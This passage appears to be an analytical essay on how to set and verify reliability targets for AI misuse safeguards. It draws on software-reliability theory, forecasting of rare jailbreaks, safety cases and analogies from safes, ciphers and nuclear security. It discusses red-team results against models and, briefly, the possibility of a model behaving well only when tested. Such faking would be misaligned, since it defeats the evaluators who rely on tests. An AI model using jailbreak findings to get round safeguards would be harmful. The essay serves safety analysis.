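where $a$ and $b$ describe what the observer believed before the test. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, this reduces to $t_0/(t_0+t)$. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. By the same reasoning, 1,736 clean hours of red-teaming give an even chance that similar attackers will find a universal jailbreak within the next 1,736.

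An observer who starts with strong beliefs can reach a stronger conclusion, but the testing contributes very little to it. If $a=1$, a test of $t_0$ hours raises the observer's estimate of the median time to failure from $b$ hours to $b+t_0$. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median is a million hours, the observer must already have believed it was 999,000.

Littlewood and Strigini then looked for something that could justify such a strong belief:

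- **A good development process** isn't enough by itself. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or about 92 percent.
- **Finding and fixing faults** brings diminishing returns, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.
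- **Several versions by different teams** improve reliability, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.
- **Mathematical proofs** apply to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real product or its surroundings.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that some applications need. Highly reliable software can still exist. Bell's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew that from records of many switches in service, and a new design has no such record.

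Fixing jailbreaks one at a time should also bring diminishing returns. AISI found new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after each round of fixes, which suggests that a developer may have to remove a great many before the remaining ones become rare.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also took six programs from an earlier experiment and projected how their failure rates would fall as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug the programmers needed to remove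 would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

They found one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If the software handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. A popular chatbot is at the other extreme, since it may receive more prompts in a day than testers send in a year.

In their most relevant result for layered safeguards, Butler and Finelli analyze three versions of a program that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs, or roughly $10^{-8}$ per hour at one run per second. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be anywhere from zero to $10^{-2}$ per hour.

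Testing may not reveal whether two versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails at $10^{-5}$ per hour and both fail together at $10^{-7}$ per hour. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failures. Engineers might then assume independence and claim a joint failure rate of $3\times10^{-10}$ per hour, which is over 300 times too low. A developer that multiplies the miss rates of refusal training and a classifier takes the same risk. Measuring joint failures directly avoids this mistake, but takes as long as testing the whole system.

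### How industries responded

Aviation's software standard at the time, DO-178B, fell back on rules about the development process because its drafters trusted no method of estimating software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation still demanded a very low failure probability but accepted evidence that couldn't establish it.

British nuclear guidelines instead limited how much a plant could depend on software. Safety analysts could never assume a failure probability lower than $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software, so a stricter overall target required separate protection. AI developers could do something similar by claiming only as low a bypass rate as they can test, and relying on barriers outside the chatbot to meet the rest of the target.

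IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some targets had become harder to demonstrate. The protection system for a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per demand, compared with $10^{-7}$ for the one at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that others had credited them with a universal limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ on what anyone can demonstrate. They had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

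Faster computers had made much longer tests possible by 2011, but Littlewood and Strigini noted that other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the program that checks the answers is reliable. In jailbreak testing, that program is the grader. A billion automated attacks would be poor evidence if the grader failed to recognise a new kind of harmful answer, because it would count every attack that produced one as a failed attack.

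If nobody can show that a system meets its target, Littlewood and Strigini suggest either not deploying it or openly accepting a looser target, at least at first. They regard the second option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to gather, among other things, "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. That condition has no numerical threshold, so people can reasonably disagree about when OpenAI has met it.

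### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

A test of 1,000 prompts gives more information than its success count, because some failed prompts came closer to working than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures at a larger scale. It measures each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that sending it once produces a particular harmful output. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses might still work once in 10,000 tries.

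They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)=k\,n^{-c}$$

and estimates $k$ and $c$ from the ten most effective prompts in the test. Suppose the best prompt in 100 works with probability $10^{-8}$ and the best in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the best in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the best in 100,000. A developer could therefore see a serious problem coming before any prompt had worked.

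Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict how effective the best of up to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. In 34 percent of cases it was too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sampled whole answers and checked them for key terms, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

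A developer can use these results as a warning that a larger release might cause trouble, but not to show that a safeguard meets a target of one failure in a billion. The experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far. But Butler and Finelli's warning seems relevant, since a model that works for moderately rare failures may not work for extremely rare ones, and nobody can check it at those rates.

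The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's responses, a case Jones and colleagues leave for later work. They mention a narrower 2024 method by Wu and Hilton, which estimates how likely a model is to produce one specific token on artificially generated prompts. That method is even less useful for predicting what a determined person will find.

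### A safety case, step by step

Developers can also argue for safety without showing that bypasses are extremely rare. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* sets out a five-step process for building one. The developer specifies whom the safeguards must stop and from doing what, describes the safeguards, gathers and assesses evidence about them over the next two steps, and combines everything into an argument.

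Clymer and colleagues follow this process for their hypothetical developer, which wants to show that its model adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The model could add that much harm only by helping novices along one particular route, such as developing a pathogen. Experts conclude this from tests of what the model can do.
2. The red-team results don't make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The test requests represent what novices would ask, the red-teamers are more competent on average than novices, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
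3. The calculation that turns red-team hours into expected harm uses cautious values for everything the tests don't measure.
4. Even if a jailbreak defeated every safeguard overnight, the risk would stay below the limit for at least a month.
5. The developer keeps testing after release, and corrects any problem within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit.

If all five claims are true, the added risk stays below the limit. The developer can support some of them with direct evidence by hiring red-teamers with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them well for success, and rehearsing its response to a new jailbreak. The claim that the model behaves normally in tests needs fresh evidence for each new model. Clymer and colleagues supported this claim in 2025 partly by arguing that models couldn't yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing.

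The weakest premise is probably that the unmeasured values are cautious. The example's only evidence for these values is expert judgement about how many people a year will attempt an attack, how long they will persist and how often they will succeed. Large attacks are rare, so the experts have little data to learn from, and they couldn't infer much from a year without an attack.

Expert judgement therefore has much the same role here as prior belief in Littlewood and Strigini's formula. If the other claims in the safety case hold, the developer still needs only a bypass rate that red-teamers can realistically test.

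The example works better for harms that can be caused in only a few ways than for cyberattacks, which can take many forms. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing especially easy cases, such as a malware task that looks almost innocent. If attackers can't get help even with that, they probably can't get it for more obviously malicious tasks. The developer would still need evidence that the chosen task is one of the easiest.

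### Does each step follow from the evidence?

Even with better estimates, the argument could fail because a conclusion doesn't follow from its supporting claims. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) say that each step should be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. They acknowledge that meeting this standard can require more evidence.

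Red-team testing can make a system look safer than it is, even when individual red-teamers are more competent than members of the public. Suppose 50 red-teamers each have a 2 percent chance of finding a jailbreak, while 10,000 members of the public each have a 0.1 percent chance. Each red-teamer is 20 times as likely to succeed as a member of the public, but the red team as a whole has only a 64 percent chance of finding a jailbreak, while the public is almost certain to find one.

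Clymer and colleagues anticipate this problem by having their developer's testers look for jailbreaks that other people have posted or sold. For the step to be deductive, the developer would also have to claim, with evidence, that its testers will find a shared jailbreak before novices can make much use of it.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since written about AI in several papers cited by *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal on Chinese safety terminology. Their contribution to AISI's 2024 conference on safety frameworks, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draws lessons from the engineering of critical systems. In the title of another paper, they say that AI assurance needs a systems engineering approach. This generally means analysing the whole product and the people who run it, as well as the model. For a chatbot, that analysis would include the software faults that let answers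 through in Anthropic's first bounty.

A developer could address such criticism by making every uncertain estimate more pessimistic. Clymer and colleagues, who weren't responding to Bloomfield and Rushby, warn that this can go too far, because evaluations that keep "crying wolf" burden companies without good reason.

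## Are targets made for accidents the right standard against attackers?

A failure target can be worth setting even if no test could show that a system meets it. Some AI researchers argue that the required reliability should depend on how much harm a failure could do, whatever the technology. Security specialists mostly set standards differently, because an attack's chance of success depends on what the attacker learns and decides to do.

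### The argument from harm

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who compares AI with nuclear power. Russell says that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

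The numbers are rough. The conclusion implies that the present risk of extinction is about one in 1,000 a year, and Russell doesn't explain in the interview where that comes from. Koch gives his meltdown figure, one in a million, in a newspaper column. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage is looser, at one in 10,000 per reactor-year. But the argument depends only on the premise that extinction should be much less likely than a meltdown. Applying Russell's ratio to the US benchmark gives a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year.

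Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, counts reliability in "nines". A system that works 99 percent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. For a reliability of $p$, the number of nines is

$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

Each extra nine makes a system last ten times as long on average before it fails. Hendrycks points out that if the failure would destroy civilisation, an extra nine multiplies civilisation's expected lifespan by ten. His example of a negligible risk is a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01 percent per century, or one in a million a year. That is 100 to 1,000 times looser than Russell's limit, so even people who accept the principle can disagree widely about the number. Hendrycks also warns that nines don't measure severity, and that copying safety measures from one technology to another can be misleading.

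Russell was talking about AI that humans can't control, and Hendrycks about catastrophes in general. Neither was setting a target for jailbreaks, but the principle should also cover misuse if misuse could kill as many people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds the same principle in every safety-critical field it examines, including rail signalling and medical devices. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" made by otherwise smart people.

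Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, turn the principle into thresholds a company could use to limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might set a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the chance that cybercriminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. Using the same units for every kind of harm would help the company decide how to divide its safety budget between areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Choosing the limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

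Koessler and colleagues don't want these thresholds to decide releases automatically, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They recommend using the thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They also expect companies to be tempted to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no assessor can easily control the overall estimate.

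### Why an attack has no fixed probability

When a valve in one plant breaks from corrosion, that doesn't make valves elsewhere more likely to break. But a criminal who finds a jailbreak can post it the same day for others to use, or save it until it would do the most damage.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how this can lead a defender to the wrong decision. In its example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. The attacker will choose whichever attack is more likely to succeed.

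A conventional analysis predicts attack B and recommends defending heavily against it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is then a 40 percent chance that he learns it wouldn't and switches to A. The expected deaths are:

| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate B first |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

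The best defence changes even though the defender's estimates for A and B were correct. The defender did not know what the attacker could find out.

Chatbots make this sort of investigation easy, because before buying equipment or contacting accomplices, an attacker can keep sending requests until one works. Brown and Cox also consider attackers who wait until their chance of success reaches a minimum they have set. Patient attackers succeed more often when they act, so the average success rate over everyone's attempts understates the danger from them.

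Publishing an estimate can also change the risk. In another of their examples, the attacker reads the defender's analysis and picks the attack ranked most likely to succeed. FAR.AI's leaderboard could help a criminal in the same way. But if the ranking were kept secret, customers and governments couldn't tell which products are badly defended.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached a similar conclusion about terrorism. It advised the department to consider alternatives to fixed attack probabilities, because attackers respond to defences. Ignoring their ability to switch targets overstates how well a defence works, and ignoring deterrence understates it. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already criticised multiplying the probability of an attack by its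 chance of success and its consequences. Estimating the actual harm from bypasses involves the same kind of product, which has the same weakness if the attacker's choices make its terms depend on each other.

Ezell et al. (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, still defended the use of probabilities while acknowledging limitations. The National Research Council recorded the disagreement and noted that models based on game theory, which represent each side's responses to the other, couldn't yet handle realistic problems. The critics are right that a single fixed bypass probability describes an attacker poorly. But a defender still has to decide where to spend money, and a range of probabilities may be more useful for that decision than no estimate.

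### Leveson's objection applies without an attacker

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, doubts that engineers can predict the likelihood even of accidents. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), she argues that past failure rates are a poor guide because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use a system over time. Analysts also tend to examine failures one at a time and assume they're independent, so they can miss a crash caused by several minor failures at once, such as losing altitude and airspeed readings in bad visibility.

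One of Leveson's examples is the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, citing backup hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson replies that backups don't prevent design errors, and that rigorous development doesn't help if the software's requirements are wrong, which she says is the usual cause of software-related accidents.

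Leveson's own method, STPA, looks for unsafe behaviour by the whole system, including cases where every part works as designed. On the Black Hawk, it found realistic ways for each of the supposedly improbable failures to occur. In another project, a navy put a ship into service without using the STPA results, and within two months the ship hit a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the accident resembled a scenario that STPA had identified. She calls these examples from her group's work anecdotal, so they show that official estimates can be badly wrong, but not how often.

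She proposes judging how strong the controls against a hazard are instead of estimating its likelihood. Her simplest version has four levels:

1. Design removes the cause.
2. Design makes the cause less common or keeps it under control.
3. The system or its operators detect the cause and limit the damage.
4. Only training and procedures stand in the way.

For a chatbot, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data would probably rank highest. Classifiers might belong at the second or third level, and a usage policy that asks people not to make weapons would be at the fourth. A developer could rank safeguards this way without knowing how many criminals use its product. But a classifier that misses one attack in ten would get the same rank as one that misses one in 10,000. Leveson suggests finer grades within each level, and the obvious way to grade a classifier is to measure what fraction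 of attacks it misses.

Leveson's critique is therefore a stronger argument against trusting a calculated failure rate of $10^{-9}$ than against measuring bypass rates. Her *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* applies the same thinking to both fields, and recommends enforcing limits on how the whole system behaves instead of making each component more reliable.

### A limit on harm can survive an unstable bypass rate

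Supporters of numerical targets can answer much of this by pointing out that society can limit the harm it will accept per year, even if the bypass rate changes from week to week. Such a limit fits Russell's request, quoted by NDTV, that governments "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

Suppose a regulator allows a chatbot to add at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a serious attack. In an ordinary year 20 people try seriously, 5 percent of them find a bypass, and one in 1,000 of those who find one goes on to carry out an attack. The expected number of attacks is

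$$20\times0.05\times0.001=0.001\ \text{per year}$$

which just meets the limit. Then someone posts a working jailbreak that the developer can't fix for a year. All 20 people can use it, and it attracts another 180. The expected number rises to 0.2, or 200 times the limit.

If one year in ten is like this, the long-run average is about 21 times the limit. Halving the bypass rate in ordinary years would reduce that average by only about 2 percent. Fixing each posted jailbreak within a week would cut the average to about 1.4 times the limit, assuming the attacks would otherwise be spread evenly over the year. So a developer with a harm limit would put much more effort into finding and fixing shared jailbreaks than one aiming only for a low attack success rate.

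When the probabilities themselves are uncertain, Brown and Cox suggest that the defender list the plausible ranges of attacker behaviour and choose the defence that does best in the worst case. A developer could similarly try to show that expected harm stays below the limit both in years with a leak and in years without one. Somebody still has to decide which cases are plausible, and if the range is wide enough, no product will pass. The critics' objections rule out treating a bypass rate as a constant, but the harm limit can still serve as a goal, although it is hard to verify.

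### Safes rated in minutes

Makers of burglary-resistant safes claim that a safe will resist certain kinds of attack for a set time, not that burglars will fail. The standard from UL (2009), a US product-safety organisation, has classes from TL-15 up to TXTL-60X6. The letters show whether the testers use tools, torches or explosives, and the first number is how many minutes the safe must hold out.

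To earn a TL-15 rating, a safe must hold out for 15 minutes against two skilled attackers who have the manufacturer's drawings. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. A TL-30 safe must last 30 minutes. The clock runs only while tools touch the safe, so a real burglary takes longer. Safe and Vault Store points out that the extra time gives others more chance to catch the burglar. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) describes the threat to a building in terms of the attackers' tools, number and sophistication.

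The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak is the closest AI equivalent to a safe's rating. An expert working for AISI broke one model's biology safeguards in 10 minutes, less than the 15 minutes a TL-15 safe must resist attack. The later model took seven hours, while UL's longest class requires one. AISI had inside knowledge of GPT-5.6's defences, much as safe testers have the manufacturer's drawings. Bug-bounty totals fit less well because they add up many people's hours, while a safe's rating describes what one pair of attackers can do.

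A more important difference is that each safe has to be opened separately, while many people can use the same jailbreak. Burglars would need at least 500 hours of tool time to open 1,000 TL-30 safes. If a jailbreak takes 500 hours to find, that works out to half an hour per person if 1,000 people use it, and 18 seconds if 100,000 do. A safe's owner also knows roughly how long the police take to arrive. A developer that wants to rate its safeguards in hours would need to publish how quickly it notices and fixes jailbreaks, since a 40-hour barrier is of little value if a fix takes a month.

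### Computation needed to break a cipher

Cryptographers rate a cipher, a method of scrambling data with a secret key, by the work needed to break it. If the best known attack takes about $2^n$ steps, the cipher has $n$ bits of security. At 128 bits, a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. Adding one bit doubles the attacker's work but barely increases the user's.

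FAR.AI's dollar figures measure effort in a similar way. They range from $58 for the weakest model to over $14,000 for the strongest two, a factor of at least 240, or about eight bits in cryptographic terms. But developers have no equivalent of a longer key, since a stricter classifier threshold also blocks more innocent users.

Even in cryptography, a security rating depends on the best *known* attack. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for encryption that would resist quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. Other cryptographers had studied the underlying method for more than a decade. A break like this affects everyone who uses the cipher, so it is a better analogy for a universal jailbreak than a burgled safe is. It is also a reason to be careful about relying on a claim that nobody has found a jailbreak yet.

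Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about the system except the key. By that standard, the fair test is one with privileged access, like AISI's, and a safeguard that works only while attackers don't understand it deserves little credit. Secrecy does give developers time to fix weaknesses, but they have to use that time, because attackers keep what they learn about a safeguard.

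### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

For attacks, the nuclear industry in Russell's comparison uses a defined adversary as its standard rather than a failure probability. US plants must be able to defeat this "design basis threat", a group of attackers with particular weapons, vehicles and possibly help from an insider, though the exact details are secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk.

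At least once every three years, the Commission runs exercises in which a mock force attacks each nuclear plant. The guards have to stop it from disabling the equipment that prevents damage to the core. Each exercise starts with an attack, so nobody has to estimate how often terrorists attack nuclear plants. Plant operators aren't required to defend against an enemy state, which is the government's job.

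This seems the most useful model for chatbots. A regulator could specify, for example, that two experts with ordinary accounts, 200 hours and $20,000 of computing must not obtain a universal jailbreak before the developer stops them. The test would include the developer's monitoring and account bans, just as exercises at nuclear plants include the guards. Results would be comparable across developers because all of them would face the same threat.

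One weakness is that real attackers may be stronger than the defined ones. The Commission strengthened its defined attacker after the attacks of September 2001, and an AI regulator would have to revise its own far more often, because attack tools improve within months. Someone also has to decide how strong an attacker the safeguards must withstand. That decision depends on how much harm a successful attack could do, so Russell's principle applies here too.

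### Covert tests at airports

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of about 96 percent. The official results are classified. In 2017 ABC reported a miss rate of around 80 percent in newer tests. The 86 percent jailbreak success rate against Claude's refusal training alone falls between these two rates.

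Passengers who went through those checkpoints boarded aircraft whose makers had to meet the $10^{-9}$ limit for each catastrophic failure condition. Air travel's numbers for accidents and for attackers therefore differ by about nine orders of magnitude, though the comparison is awkward because one is a rate per hour and the other a rate per attempt. Even so, bombings of US airliners stayed extremely rare, so a screening layer can perform terribly in tests without leading to frequent disasters.

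Few people try to bring a bomb onto a plane, and fear of getting caught may deter some who otherwise would. Intelligence work can stop others before they reach the airport. The testers also knew the screening procedures well. The government still found the result unacceptable, reassigned the acting head of the screening agency, and ordered more training.

A chatbot has less of this outside help. A failed smuggler risks arrest at the checkpoint, but a failed jailbreaker usually loses an account at worst and can try again in a minute. Developers who cite the rarity of AI-assisted attacks as evidence of good safeguards have a weak argument, for the same reason that a quiet year at the airport didn't show that the screeners were finding the weapons.

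### When a substitute lowers the required reliability

Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June partly by arguing that weaker models could do what the reported bypass had unlocked. This can be a good argument, and we can use a limit on harm to judge when it is. Koessler and colleagues note that where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, we have to estimate the baseline risk before we can set a threshold for the increase.

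Suppose $N$ people a year attempt an attack, and each gets past a model's safeguards with probability $b$. With the model's help their chance of success is $m$, and with the best substitute it is $s$. The number of successful attacks that the model adds is

$$N\,b\,(m-s)$$

With 100 attempts a year and a limit of 0.001 added attacks, the highest acceptable bypass probability depends heavily on the substitute:

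| Situation | $m$ | $s$ | Highest acceptable $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Slightly weaker substitute | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Equal substitute | 1% | 1% | Any |
| New model, old substitute | 5% | 1% | 0.025% |

In the second row, a substitute that is nearly as good makes the requirement ten times looser. If the substitute is equally good, this model's safeguards make no difference to the number of attacks. In the last row, a more capable model makes the requirement four times stricter than it was with no substitute.

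The substitute has to work equally well for the person using it. An open-weight model that matches a commercial one on benchmarks may still need expensive hardware and some skill to run, so $s$ could be close to $m$ for an expert and much lower for a novice. Switching between commercial products also has drawbacks for an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which a refused attacker might find a weaker model, settle for something less severe, or attract the attention of security staff. Good safeguards on one product can therefore reduce harm even when a poorly defended rival exists, though by less than if every developer had them.

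The substitute argument is sound for judging one company's decision but misleading when applied to the whole industry. If two companies sell equally capable models with no safeguards, each can truthfully say that its model adds no risk. Yet with the numbers above, 100 attempts at a 1 percent chance of success still produce one attack a year, a thousand times the limit.

A regulator could deal with this by limiting the combined risk. US rules for rocket launches are a small precedent. Koessler and colleagues describe how the rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, such as explosive debris and toxic gas, and later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined. A combined limit for AI models would be harder to run, because the companies would have to divide it among themselves or let the regulator do so. But it would at least stop each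 company from treating the others' weak safeguards as part of the natural background risk.

As models become more capable, the argument that attackers could just use another model fails first for the newest abilities. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which implies that a new ability has no open substitute for roughly that long. By Anthropic's own account, if a bypass in June had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, attackers would have had no equal substitute, even if other models could do what the Amazon researchers' bypass unlocked.

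Once open models have the same ability, an attacker can download the same help, so a developer could reasonably relax its blocks on that ability and refuse fewer innocent programmers. The total danger will have risen by then, and protection will have to come from outside the chatbot, for example from software makers that fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.
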